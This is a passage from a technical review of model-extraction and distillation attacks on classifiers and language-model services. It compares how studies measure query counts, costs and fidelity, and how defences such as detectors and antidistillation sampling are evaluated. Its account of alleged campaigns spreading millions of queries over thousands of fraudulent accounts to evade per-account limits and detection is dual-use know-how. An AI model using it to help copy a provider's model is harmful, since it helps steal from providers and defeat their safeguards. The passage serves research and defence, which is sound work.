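In the CIFAR-10 experiments, this omission can hide a difference of 31 points in fidelity. Two surrogates attack the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch, both with CIFAR-10 pictures and labels only. One is SimpleNet, a smaller network trained from scratch, and the other is a pre-trained ResNet-18. Neither has the target's architecture, so both attacks belong to the same combination. After 1,000 queries, SimpleNet has 51.01% fidelity and the ResNet-18 has 82.50%. Replacing the ResNet-18 with a pre-trained ResNet-34, which matches the target's architecture, moves the attack into a different combination but changes fidelity by less than four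 points. After 45,000 queries, the gap within the combination has shrunk to two points and the gap between combinations to 0.1.

Design differences explain some of the gap between SimpleNet and ResNet-18, but the figures still show that two attacks in the same group can be much further apart than two in different groups, especially when queries are few. Being in the same group is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair. Adding whether the surrogate was pre-trained would double the grid to 48 combinations, and 29 of the 47 papers could not be placed in it with confidence.

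### Disputed labels

Even the types of data are debatable. When the attacker holds the half of a dataset that the target did not train on, the reviewers call it original data because it is much closer to the target's training data than pictures from another source would be. Under a stricter definition, only the pictures the target trained on are original, and the other half is problem-domain data.

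The stricter definition usefully separates attackers who query the target's training pictures from those who query new ones, while the reviewers' definition groups them together. A network usually labels its own training pictures almost perfectly, so an attacker who queries them gets nearly the true labels and sees few of the target's mistakes. On new pictures, a target with 94% accuracy gives about six wrong labels in every hundred, and a surrogate can learn from them how the target errs. An attacker seeking fidelity may therefore do better with new pictures, though one seeking accuracy has little reason to prefer either kind.

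A similar problem arises when a supposedly unrelated collection contains some relevant pictures. Some researchers remove the overlap, while others measure it but leave it in. The reviewers labelled all such collections non-problem-domain because more than half of the pictures in each were unrelated, so a collection with this label could be nearly half relevant. Even the same researchers can classify one attack in two ways. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists an early attack by Papernot and colleagues as using original or problem-domain data, while the review lists it only under original data.

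The term "data-free" causes the most confusion. Some researchers call an attack data-free only if it uses no real data at any stage. Others, including the reviewers, require only that the surrogate itself be trained without real data. The reviewers concede that an attacker who needs real pictures to train a generator needs the same data as one who sends those pictures directly to the target. They chose the looser definition because many attacks that send no real pictures rely on public generators that other people have already trained on real pictures.

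The choice of definition greatly affects how impressive a result looks. Oliynyk and colleagues generated their images with Stable Diffusion, a public model trained on a vast number of real images. With 10,000 of these generated images, their surrogate reached 78.51% accuracy. An earlier data-free attack, which also received only labels, needed 20 million queries to reach 78.72% against a somewhat more accurate target. The newer attack used one two-thousandth of the queries, and the team presents it as evidence that an attacker with little knowledge does not need millions. But part of the reduction in queries probably came from what the generator and the pre-trained surrogate had already learned. Measuring that part would require running the earlier method with the same generator and starting weights.

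### Extraction as a labelling service

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked how much, if anything, an attacker with good data gains from querying the target. They used two main targets. One classified CIFAR-10 pictures with 95.54% accuracy. The other was a version of the language model BERT trained for MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This model scored 83.64%. The attacker queried the target with a random share of its actual training inputs, without their labels.

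| Share of the training inputs held by the attacker | CIFAR-10 surrogate | MNLI surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| The target itself | 95.54% | 83.64% |

The surrogates in the table were trained on the target's probabilities. Shafran and colleagues then trained models on the same inputs with the true labels, as a baseline for what an attacker with this data could achieve without extraction. These models did almost as well. When the target returned only labels, the surrogate and the baseline were equivalent. Probabilities added about four points when the attacker had little data and nothing when it had more. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the target mostly acts as a "labeling oracle", a service that labels data the attacker already has. They add that paying people for the labels might often be cheaper.

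Shafran and colleagues also tested whether extra queries could make up for missing data. They fixed the number of queries at the size of the target's training set and filled the remaining queries with random images, pictures from other datasets, or artificial inputs from a generator trained to find points where surrogate and target disagree. Attackers who already had a good share of the original data gained little from any of these additions. From all their experiments, Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to data from the target's distribution matters more than other factors, including how the attacker chooses queries.

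The design favours this conclusion in one respect, because the attacker queried the same inputs the target was trained on. The target's labels for those inputs should be almost identical to the true ones, so it is unsurprising that the two sets of labels produced equally good models. The finding also concerns only accuracy, as Shafran and colleagues explicitly set fidelity aside. True labels contain no information about the target's mistakes, so an attacker who wants a faithful copy can't get one by hiring people to label pictures.

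### Testing the choice of queries separately

If data matter so much, a high score does not show that an attacker chose queries well. Shafran and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark that measures only how well the attacker chooses queries. They illustrate it with a simple classifier whose boundary is the line y = αx. Only inputs with x between 20 and 80 matter for the task, but the attacker doesn't know this. Because the boundary follows the same line outside that range, the attacker can learn α just as well from irrelevant inputs as from relevant ones.

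Now suppose the classifier uses a different line on each side of the relevant range. Each new line has its own slope and intercept, so an attacker who doesn't know which range is relevant must estimate five numbers instead of one. With two new lines on each side, the attacker must estimate nine. The classifier is no harder to describe within the relevant range, but the attacker now wastes queries outside it.

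The benchmark does the same to a real model, using a detector to judge whether each query resembles the target's training data. If a query does not, the target returns a plausible label unrelated to its real decision boundaries. An attack can then succeed only by finding relevant inputs or sending a very large number of queries. Shafran and colleagues present this as a way to test attacks, not as a defence. To rank methods for choosing queries, a researcher would still have to give every attacker the same starting data, because an attacker with original data could pass the test without skill.

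The journal version, *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2024), still finds that data matter most. Its abstract ends with a call to redefine the goals of extraction attacks, on the grounds that current evaluations misinterpret the attacks' performance.

### Where the two studies agree

*Attackers Can Do Better* supports the main finding with a different design. Oliynyk and colleagues tested active learning, in which the attacker trains a first surrogate and uses it to select the most useful of the remaining inputs. They also tested adding adversarial examples, and a combination of the two. With 10,000 queries on artificial pictures, the best of these methods raised accuracy by 3.6 to 4.9 points, depending on the target. Replacing the artificial pictures with randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures raised it by 18 to 22 points. Selection helped even less when the data were already good. Against the ResNet-34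 target trained from scratch, optimised selection of CIFAR-10 pictures gained only one to two points over random selection.

The two teams nevertheless draw opposite conclusions about the danger. Shafran and colleagues consider the practical threat exaggerated, because an attacker without data from the target's distribution needs an enormous number of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues think previous studies have underestimated it. They disagree partly because they tried different data. To attack a CIFAR-10 target, Shafran and colleagues replaced the original data with images of house numbers and with CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Oliynyk and colleagues found that an attacker can get fairly close with data that are merely similar. They used CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and came within about six points of their best target's accuracy after 45,000 queries.

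The teams also set different standards for success. Shafran and colleagues require a surrogate to perform nearly as well as the target and to need no more samples than the target's training did. The surrogate trained on 10,000 artificial pictures easily meets the sample limit but would fail on performance, because it trails its target by 15 points. The result still weakens the claim that attackers without the original data need enormous numbers of queries, because they can now easily get some of the missing knowledge from a public generator.

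### Should studies hold knowledge fixed?

Real attackers use whatever models and data they can get. Someone copying a commercial image classifier would download a pre-trained network, collect similar pictures from the internet and generate more if necessary. A study that forbids these steps to keep its comparison controlled may underestimate the risk to the provider. The 2025 review gives some weight to this concern and recommends that researchers also test attacks on real services. However, a service may conceal the details of its model and change it without notice, and outsiders may be unable to measure a surrogate's accuracy on the original task.

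However, a test in which everything varies cannot show why an attack succeeded. If a new attack combines a better generator, pre-trained weights and a new way of choosing queries, its score measures their combined effect. To attribute the attack's success to the new way of choosing queries, a researcher must also run the old way with the same generator and weights. The researcher can still give both methods everything a realistic attacker would have, as long as both receive the same things.

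How well a method of choosing queries works can also depend on what the attacker already knows. *Army of Thieves* (2024) notes that a single surrogate may select noisy inputs that harm its own training, depending on its capacity and the data used to pre-train it. Its attack trains several surrogates of different sizes and selects the inputs on which they are collectively uncertain. A selection method that works well with one pre-trained network may therefore work badly with another, so researchers should repeat the comparison at more than one level of knowledge. The number of queries also affects the result. In the experiments with artificial pictures, active learning lowered accuracy against the pre-trained target by 2.1 points at 5,000 queries and raised it by 4.9 points at 10,000.

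## What an attack costs

Papers usually measure the resources an attack needs by counting queries, but the count can mean different things. The *number of queries* is how many calls an attack needs to reach its result. The *query budget* is the most calls the attacker may make. Oliynyk and colleagues note that papers sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, although the number of queries depends on the method, while the budget depends on outside limits such as a cap set by the service, the attacker's money, or a detector that blocks suspicious customers. The *data budget* is the number of distinct inputs the attacker has available to send.

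If a researcher allows an attack 50,000 queries but the surrogate stops improving after 18,000, reporting 50,000 makes the attack appear to need almost three times as many queries as it does. If the surrogate is still improving at 50,000, that figure shows only where the researcher stopped. This ambiguity remains in the 2025 review, whose table gives the largest number of queries in each paper because the reviewers found it hard to work out how many each attack needed.

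The data budget can be smaller or larger than the query budget. An attacker with 5,000 prompts and 50,000 permitted calls can send each prompt ten times. If the target is a classifier that always gives the same answer, the attacker learns nothing from the 45,000 repeats. A language model that picks its words partly at random will give new answers, which may be useful training material, though they still cover only 5,000 prompts. An attacker with a million photographs and 10,000 permitted calls must choose which photographs to send.

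### What the count leaves out

Attackers need to keep some of the target's answers out of training and use them as a validation set, to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. If the target labels 45,000 pictures for training and 5,000 for validation, the attack has used 50,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend including the validation set in the total, as Jindal and colleagues did in one of the reviewed papers.

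Searching for good settings can cost far more than validation. An attacker who has stored 50,000 answers can train ten surrogates on them without sending more queries, so the only added cost is computing. But if the attack uses the current surrogate to help choose the next input, each new setting may need its own queries, and ten attempts could take 500,000. A paper that reports only the best attempt would still give the total as 50,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that even papers that give the price of their queries leave out the cost of training and of finding a suitable architecture and settings.

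Some queries can also require far more computation from the provider than others. Popular methods for explaining a decision, such as LIME and SHAP, run the model on many altered copies of the input. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that used such explanations to closely copy a simple breast-cancer classifier with 100 queries. If each explanation took 1,000 runs of the model, the provider would have run it 100,000 times. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to say whether their query counts refer to requests or runs of the model.

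Answers also differ in how much information they contain. One attack in the same review, MEGEX, receives a gradient with each answer, which shows how the output would change if each input value changed slightly. It reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, while an earlier attack that received only probabilities needed 20 million. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values, so MEGEX received about 7.7 billion numbers in its gradients. The earlier attack received ten probabilities per query, or 200 million numbers. MEGEX used one eighth of the queries but received about 38 times as many numbers. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting the size and precision of each response alongside the number of requests.

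### Adjusting for the size of the target

Copying a large model that performs a hard task should take more queries than copying a small one that performs an easy task. Researchers have therefore proposed dividing the number of queries by the size of the target model's training set or by the model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), but the choice of divisor can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

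Suppose attack P sends 50,000 queries to a LeNet, a small early network, trained on MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and attack R sends 100,000 queries to a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The common version of LeNet has 61,706 parameters, while a ResNet-34 with ten output classes has about 21.3 million.

| Measure | Attack P | Attack R | Cheaper attack |
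|---|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 50,000 | 100,000 | P, by a factor of 2 |
| Queries per training picture | 0.83 | 2.0 | P, by a factor of 2.4 |
| Queries per parameter | 0.81 | 0.0047 | R, by a factor of about 170 |

The number of queries per training picture compares the attacker's labelling effort with the provider's. A value below one means that the attacker queried the target with fewer pictures than the provider used to train it. The ratio is easy to interpret, but it ignores how informative the pictures are.

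Dividing the number of queries by the number of parameters makes sense when an attacker solves for the model exactly, since each parameter is then an unknown. The equation-solving attack on logistic regression, for example, needs one query per parameter. The measure can be badly misleading for attacks that train an approximate copy. If a provider replaced its network with one twice as large that gave exactly the same answers, the attacker would need the same queries and get the same copy, but the number of queries per parameter would halve.

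Neither ratio measures how hard a particular target is to copy. The two ResNet-34 targets described earlier had the same number of parameters and performed the same task, yet one was much easier to copy than the other. Outsiders also cannot calculate either ratio for a commercial service that keeps its model's size and training data secret. The safest practice is to report the raw count along with the sizes of the target and its training set, where these are known.

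### How many queries studies use and services allow

Most experiments in the 2025 review used fewer than 50,000 queries, and many used between 10,000 and 50,000. Few used between 50,000 and 100,000, or between 500,000 and a million. The number often depends on how much data is available, because attackers who send real pictures eventually run out of them. Most attacks used between 0.01 and 1 query per picture in the target's training set.

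Many experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN used more than a million queries, which the reviewers attributed to attacks without real data. According to the review, such attacks typically use at least 100 queries per training picture, or at least five million for CIFAR-10. The reviewers doubt that these attacks threaten complex tasks in practice, since CIFAR-10 pictures are small and simple. However, the attack described earlier, which used a public image generator, made only 0.2 queries per training picture.

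In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They asked how many queries outsiders could send to the respondent's system, and compared the answers with the numbers that attacks needed in 40 papers on model stealing.

| Queries | Respondents whose systems allow this many | Papers whose attacks need this many |
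|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on query counts that are rare in practice, since the attacks in 25 of the 40 papers need between 100 and 100,000 queries. But an attack that needs 50,000 queries also works on systems that allow more. It would fit within the limits of 16.7% to 24.1% of respondents' systems, depending on the exact limits of those in the 1,000-to-100,000 band. An attack that needs five million would fit within the limits of 15.6% to 16.7%. Cutting an attack from five million queries to 50,000 would therefore increase the share of systems within reach by at most 8.5 percentage points. An attack that needs only a few dozen queries might reach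 as many as 44.4%.

An attacker with an unlimited query allowance may still lose access once the provider notices the attack. The 2025 review cites a monitoring defence that can cut off suspicious customers after as few as 100 queries. An attacker with a query budget of zero may still collect training data by watching other people's inputs and the model's answers. In the survey, 44.5% of respondents reported public access to their model's outputs, but only 35.3% also let outsiders submit inputs. Grosse and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied attackers who can only observe.

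The survey is a weak guide to today's language model services. It ran from April to July 2023, recruited partly through personal contacts and social media, and excluded people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Three quarters of respondents' companies were headquartered in North America or Europe. The survey also covers systems that were never meant for outside customers. Researchers who want a budget for a particular service could instead start from the queries its legitimate customers send.

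### The campaigns that companies describe

Companies that sell access to language models have alleged extraction on a scale far beyond most experiments. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described one campaign to obtain the reasoning traces of Google's Gemini model. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from its Claude models in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and OpenAI alleged in a memorandum to Congress, quoted by The News, that DeepSeek employees wrote code to obtain outputs for distillation.

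Anthropic has since made larger claims. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* reports that the company wrote to two US senators on 10 June about a campaign that began in April. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes a further Anthropic report from September.

| Accused party | Alleged scale | Source of the figure |
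|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | Over 100,000 prompts | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Anthropic |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million exchanges | Anthropic, reported by Kundu |
| Moonshot AI, May to July 2026 | Over 23 million exchanges | Anthropic, reported by The Free Press Journal |

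Gudibande and colleagues copied a narrow skill from ChatGPT using about 6,000 questions and answers. The campaign Google described was about 17 times as large, and the one Anthropic attributes to MiniMax was more than 2,000 times as large. An experiment limited to a few thousand queries may therefore reveal little about what attackers could achieve at those scales.

Limits on individual accounts would do little to stop such a campaign. Anthropic says the first three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. The Alibaba campaign used 25,000 accounts and averaged about 1,150. Many ordinary customers could plausibly send that many over a few weeks. A cap of 1,000 queries per account therefore limits an attacker to 1,000 queries in total only if the provider can tell which accounts belong together.

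The exchange counts do not show how much training data anyone obtained. Anthropic does not define an exchange, and one programming task can involve many rounds of messages. It also says some of the traffic had uses other than collecting answers to train on directly. For example, DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. Elsewhere, Anthropic says the aim may be to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks, far fewer than the millions of exchanges.

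The September allegations also change how the data budget works. Anthropic said that Moonshot had forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, returned the answers as its own and then trained on the exchanges. It allegedly relayed nearly 300,000 of these requests in one ten-day period. An attacker who does this doesn't have to collect or invent inputs, because customers supply new ones every day. These inputs also closely match what the attacker's customers will ask in future.

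These figures are claims by companies with an interest in the matter. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. But outsiders can't check its count of exchanges from the totals and descriptions it published. It also says one network of resellers mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests, which makes it harder to decide which exchanges to count.

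Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) described Google's account as a self-assessment that presented the company as both victim and hero, and called Google's description of extraction as theft somewhat loaded. Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method.

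### Plotting fidelity against queries

Attackers' query budgets may range from 100 to millions, so a result at a single budget will be useful to few readers. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting the surrogate's fidelity against the number of queries. They also recommend a fixed-fidelity comparison of how many queries each attack needs to reach the same level. If F(q) is the fidelity after q queries and τ is the chosen level, that number is the smallest q for which F(q) ≥ τ.

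The next table shows why a single budget is not enough, using two invented attacks on the same target with the same starting data.

| Queries | Fidelity of attack A | Fidelity of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 82% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 81% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 87% | 93% |

A researcher will find A better by ten points if they test only at 5,000 queries, but B better by six if they test only at 50,000. If fidelity rises linearly between the rows, the curves cross at about 16,700 queries.

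If we fix the level of fidelity instead, which attack is better still depends on the level we choose. A reaches 80% after about 4,300 queries and B after about 9,400. Within the range tested, only B reaches 90%, after about 32,000 queries. A paper that reports only the queries needed for 80% would hide B's advantage. Reporting the full curve avoids this problem, because readers can look up the budget or level that matters to them.

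The ranking of real attacks can also change with the number of queries. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, the ResNet-34 surrogate trailed the ResNet-18 after 1,000 queries but was ahead after 45,000. Similarly, a defence that stops an attacker with 5,000 queries may fail against one with 500,000.

The size of an improvement also depends on whether a paper compares attacks at equal accuracy or at equal query counts. MEGEX needed one eighth of the earlier attack's queries to reach the same accuracy. With 20 million queries each, MEGEX scored 91.61% and the earlier attack 81.13%, a difference of about ten points. Neither the query ratio nor the accuracy gap can be calculated from the other.

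Curves take more work to produce. Measuring five budgets with three random starts each means training 15 surrogates for every attack, and each extra target or type of data multiplies that number. Researchers must also say how they produced the points. An attack planned for 50,000 queries may spend its early ones exploring, so its surrogate after 5,000 queries could be worse than one from an attack planned for 5,000. A curve made by saving the surrogate at intervals during one long run may therefore understate what an attacker with a small budget could do.

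### The price of the alternatives

Pricing an attack makes it possible to compare it with other ways of getting a similar model. An attacker with suitable unlabelled inputs can either query the target for labels or pay people for them. Gathering the inputs and training the model cost about the same either way. If the service charges p per query and people charge w per label, Q queries cost pQ and n human labels cost wn.

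Tramèr and colleagues reported a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries for Google in 2016. At that price, 50,000 queries cost $25. Having people label 50,000 pictures would cost $1,000, assuming two cents per picture. At these prices, extraction costs less than human labelling if the attacker needs fewer than 40 queries to replace each human label.

Attacks without real data can easily exceed that limit. At 100 queries per training picture, copying a CIFAR-10 target would take five million queries and cost $2,500, more than having people label all 50,000 training pictures. But an attacker without real data would also have to find pictures for people to label, which may cost little if public ones will do.

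Shafran and colleagues suggest that paying people to label data might often be cheaper than extraction, but that depends on these prices. If a human label is worth as much as one from the target, as they found, people are cheaper only when they charge less per label than the service charges per query. At Google's 2016 minimum, they would have to charge less than a twentieth of a cent. The suggestion is more plausible for expensive services, or for attacks that waste many queries. Extraction has a larger advantage where labels require an expert, such as a radiologist. But it also has costs that the price per query leaves out, such as setting up new accounts when the provider blocks the old ones.

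For language models, even the price of a query varies greatly, because services usually charge by the length of the text. Anthropic attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words), the output would cost $65,000 if the answers averaged 500 tokens and $650,000 if they averaged 5,000, as they might with long programming tasks. A study of language models should therefore report tokens as well as queries. Paying people to produce the answers also becomes much more expensive, since they must write full solutions instead of choosing labels.

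The attacker could also train a model of similar quality without using the target. Anthropic says distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently, and Google Threat Intelligence Group says the cost is significantly lower, but neither gives a figure. Oliynyk and colleagues consider it an open question how to estimate the cost of creating a model from scratch, and therefore how to judge whether an attack is cheaper.

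Copying part of a model may be cheaper than copying all of it. The 2025 review cites Okada and colleagues, who got higher scores for the same query budget when they copied an image classifier's behaviour on only some of its classes instead of all of them. Anthropic says the campaigns it detected also focused on particular abilities, such as programming and using software tools. Comparing the cost of such an attack with the cost of building the whole target model would exaggerate the saving.

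It is also a mistake to compare an attack's cost with what the provider spent on the target if the attacker could get the same result more cheaply another way. Suppose a provider spent $10 million on a model, but an attacker could match the abilities they want from it by spending $50,000 to further train a free public model. Extraction then saves the attacker at most $50,000, and if the queries and the surrogate's training cost more than that, the attacker has no financial reason to extract the model.

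## Measures of defence success and defence cost

A provider choosing a defence needs to know how it affects both attackers and everyone else. Researchers judge each of the four kinds of defence by a different quantity. The drawbacks of defences affect customers, the provider and sometimes developers of unrelated models.

### What each kind of defence reports

Researchers report a query detector's detection rate (the share of extraction traffic it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of ordinary traffic it flags). Liu and colleagues calibrate each detector on ordinary batches of queries, then test it on new batches, keeping the ordinary and attack batches the same size. If the attack batches were larger, a detector could look good just because it had more evidence.

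Researchers measure the success of output perturbation by how much it lowers the surrogate's performance. They train one surrogate on the target's ordinary answers and another, in the same way, on the altered answers to the same queries. If the first scores 60% and the second 45%, the defence has lowered the surrogate's score by 15 percentage points.

A provenance defence produces a statistical score for the signal in the surrogate. For two of the three provenance methods in their benchmark, Liu and colleagues give −log₁₀(p), where p is the probability of a result at least as strong if the surrogate carried no signal, so a p of 0.001 gives a score of 3. The third method, GINSEW, hides a wave-like pattern in the target's choice of words. Its score is a signal-to-noise ratio, which has no fixed conversion to −log₁₀(p).

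To evaluate lineage verification, a researcher puts the same test questions to a group of extracted models and a group of unrelated ones, then measures how well the replies separate the groups. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen extracted model scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, which is 50% for a useless test and 100% for a perfect one.

No formula converts these quantities into one another, because a defence can do well on one and achieve nothing on another. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, a provenance method called Radioactivity left a signal in a surrogate, which gave the provider some evidence of copying. That surrogate still scored 58.05%, compared with 58.29% for one trained on unmarked answers. Conversely, a perturbation could ruin a surrogate without leaving anything to trace.

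### Success rates and thresholds

A defence success rate turns the results of several attacks into one percentage. If n attacks on a defended target end at fidelities F₁, …, F_n, the success rate at threshold τ is

success rate = (1/n) Σ 1{Fᵢ < τ}.

Suppose four attacks end at 72%, 78%, 84% and 88%, and a defence succeeds when an attack ends below a chosen threshold. The defence succeeds against all four attacks with a threshold of 90%, two with 80% and one with 75%. A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the results can therefore largely choose the success rate.

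The rate also doesn't account for what the attacks would have achieved against an undefended target. If the same four attacks reached fidelities of 73%, 79%, 85% and 89% without the defence, then the defence lowered each by one point, but the success rates at the three thresholds would be 100%, 50% and 25% with or without it.

Weak attacks also inflate a defence's success rate. Adding four attacks that never exceed 40% fidelity raises the success rate at the 80% threshold from 50% to 75%, although the provider is no safer. An attacker will choose whichever method works best, so the provider learns more from the highest fidelity, 88% here, than from the share of attacks that failed. A study that uses a threshold should set it in advance, based on what a useful copy would require.

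### Why a 99% detector can be wrong 99% of the time

A detector that flags 99% of extracting accounts and 1% of ordinary ones will flag 990 extracting accounts and 10 ordinary ones in a test set with 1,000 of each. Its precision on that set, the share of flagged accounts that are extracting, is 99%.

Now suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are extracting the model. The detector catches 99 of them but also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 ordinary customers. Precision falls to 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%. At ten minutes per account, reviewing all the flagged accounts would take staff nearly 1,700 hours.

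In general, if a share π of accounts is extracting, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

In a large campaign, π is much higher. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had been used for extraction. If 24,000 of a provider's million accounts were extracting, the same detector would have a precision of about 71%. Researchers should therefore report the detection and false-alarm rates separately, so that providers can calculate the precision for their own traffic.

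In the example with 100 attackers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the flagged accounts to belong to attackers. Even if a detector raised no false alarms, a researcher would have to test it on about 30,000 ordinary accounts to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below 1 in 10,000.

Studies must also specify whether they measure false alarms per batch of queries or per customer. If a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate per batch, an ordinary customer who sends 50 batches has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms are independent. A per-batch rate that looks harmless can therefore mean false alarms for a large share of regular customers.

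### What a defence costs, and who pays

Wrongful blocks are only one part of the cost of a defence.

| Part of the cost | What to measure | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost accuracy | The target's accuracy with and without the defence | Customers |
| Damaged explanations | Readability and usefulness of the full answer | Customers who need more than the final answer |
| Retries | Calls needed per correct answer | Customers who pay per call, or the provider if they pay a flat fee |
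| Wrongful blocks | Ordinary accounts blocked or restricted | Those customers, and the provider through lost sales |
| Delay | Time added to each answer | Customers |
| Computation and storage | Extra processing and records per query | The provider, and customers if prices rise |
| False accusations | Independent models identified as copies | The developers of those models |

Lineage verification leaves the service unchanged, so it doesn't directly affect customers, but some provenance defences do. DAWN, for example, returns wrong labels for a small fraction of queries so that a surrogate will learn them.

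Retries can raise a customer's bill by more than the fall in accuracy suggests. If each call independently has probability a of giving a correct answer, a customer needs 1/a calls on average to get one. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% raises this average from 1.11 to 1.43 calls, an increase of 29%. The increase is larger if the loss of accuracy is uneven across questions. If the 70% is an average of 95% on half of the questions and 45% on the rest, the customer needs an average of 1.64 calls per question.

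Libon and colleagues count retries among the costs of antidistillation sampling. They estimated the average number of calls using only the questions that the target solved within 16 attempts (over 90% of the total), so the true average is higher. Customers will also retry only if they recognise that an answer is wrong, and those who don't will rely on it.

### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) shifts the target's token probabilities towards tokens that would harm a model trained on them. The provider can't know which surrogate an attacker will train, so it uses its own small model, the proxy, as a stand-in. Let ℓ be the proxy's error on a set of reasoning problems. For each candidate token, the provider wants to know how much ℓ would rise if the proxy took one training step on that token.

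Calculating this directly would require a separate training step and test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the target writes a word. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a small training step, the rise in ℓ is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, one of ℓ and one of the token's log-probability. The same inner product gives the rate at which the token's log-probability changes when the proxy's weights move in the direction that increases ℓ. The provider therefore moves the weights a small distance ε in that direction, once, and keeps the result as a slightly worse copy of the proxy. It can then score every token by comparing the two copies:

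Δ(token) = [log p_worse(token) − log p_proxy(token)] / ε.

A token scores highly if the worse copy considers it more likely than the original does. The target draws its next token with probability proportional to

exp(log p_target(token)/τ + λΔ(token)),

where τ is the temperature, which controls how random ordinary sampling is, and λ is the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, the target answers as usual.

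The provider must run both copies of the proxy for every token. In the experiments, the target had 7 billion parameters and the proxy 3 billion, so the defence nearly doubled the computation. The same proxy would add relatively little computation to a much larger target.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, with a surrogate from a different model family than the proxy. They compared it with raising the temperature, which makes the target choose unlikely words more often. Either method can spoil the answers as training material if the provider pushes it far enough, so the two should be compared by how much accuracy the target loses. Raising the temperature enough to bring the surrogate below its accuracy before distillation cut the target's accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the target could still score 70%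 when the surrogate fell below that level.

Libon and colleagues summarise the trade-off as about 40% lower surrogate accuracy for a 20% fall in target accuracy, in settings where the target still scores at least 70% on GSM8K. Savani and colleagues plot the trade-off but do not state these two figures. The percentages in the summary could be relative falls or falls in percentage points. The difference is small for the target, since a target that ends at 70% would have started at 87.5% if the fall is relative and at 90% if it is in percentage points.

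The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the surrogate. Suppose it would score 65% without the defence and 30% without any answers from the target. A fall of 40 percentage points leaves it at 25%, so the attacker would have done better not to train on the answers. A relative fall of 40% leaves it at 39%, nine points higher than without the answers. Libon and colleagues use "percentage points" for another result, which suggests, but does not prove, that the 40% is relative. They also recovered much of the surrogate's loss with simple countermeasures, so under either reading the figure applies only to an attacker who trains on the answers as received.

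Accuracy measures only final answers, so it also misses damage to explanations. Savani and colleagues print sample answers produced by antidistillation sampling and by raising the temperature, at similar target accuracies. Under antidistillation sampling, the working reads almost normally at about 82% accuracy. At about 71%, the working for a question on a painter's sales is mostly the word "fiber" and an apology for being unable to help, followed by a clear solution and the correct answer. Raising the temperature produced readable working for the same question, although it initially swapped the numbers of large and small paintings.

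*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports similar cases, including working that switches between languages, and argues that tests of a defence must also assess whether the reasoning is fluent and usable. The paper promotes a rival defence, but the samples from Savani and colleagues support this point. A correct answer with incoherent working is of little use to students learning a method or engineers checking a calculation.

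### What "lossless" means

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against attackers who spread their queries over many accounts. The provider leaves the target's probabilities alone and changes only the random numbers used to draw from them. It sorts queries into buckets by meaning, counts how many queries each account has sent to each bucket, and uses the bucket and the count to determine the random numbers. Every customer's third question about fractions therefore uses the same random numbers.

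Diao and colleagues call a defence lossless if it meets two conditions for each account. Each answer must have the same probability distribution as it would without the defence, and an account's answers must remain independent of one another. Someone with a single account therefore cannot tell that the defence exists. An attacker who pools answers from many accounts, however, gets near-duplicates. In the simplest version, which ignores the content of queries, 50 accounts that each request 20,000 pictures receive a million pictures but only 20,000 different ones.

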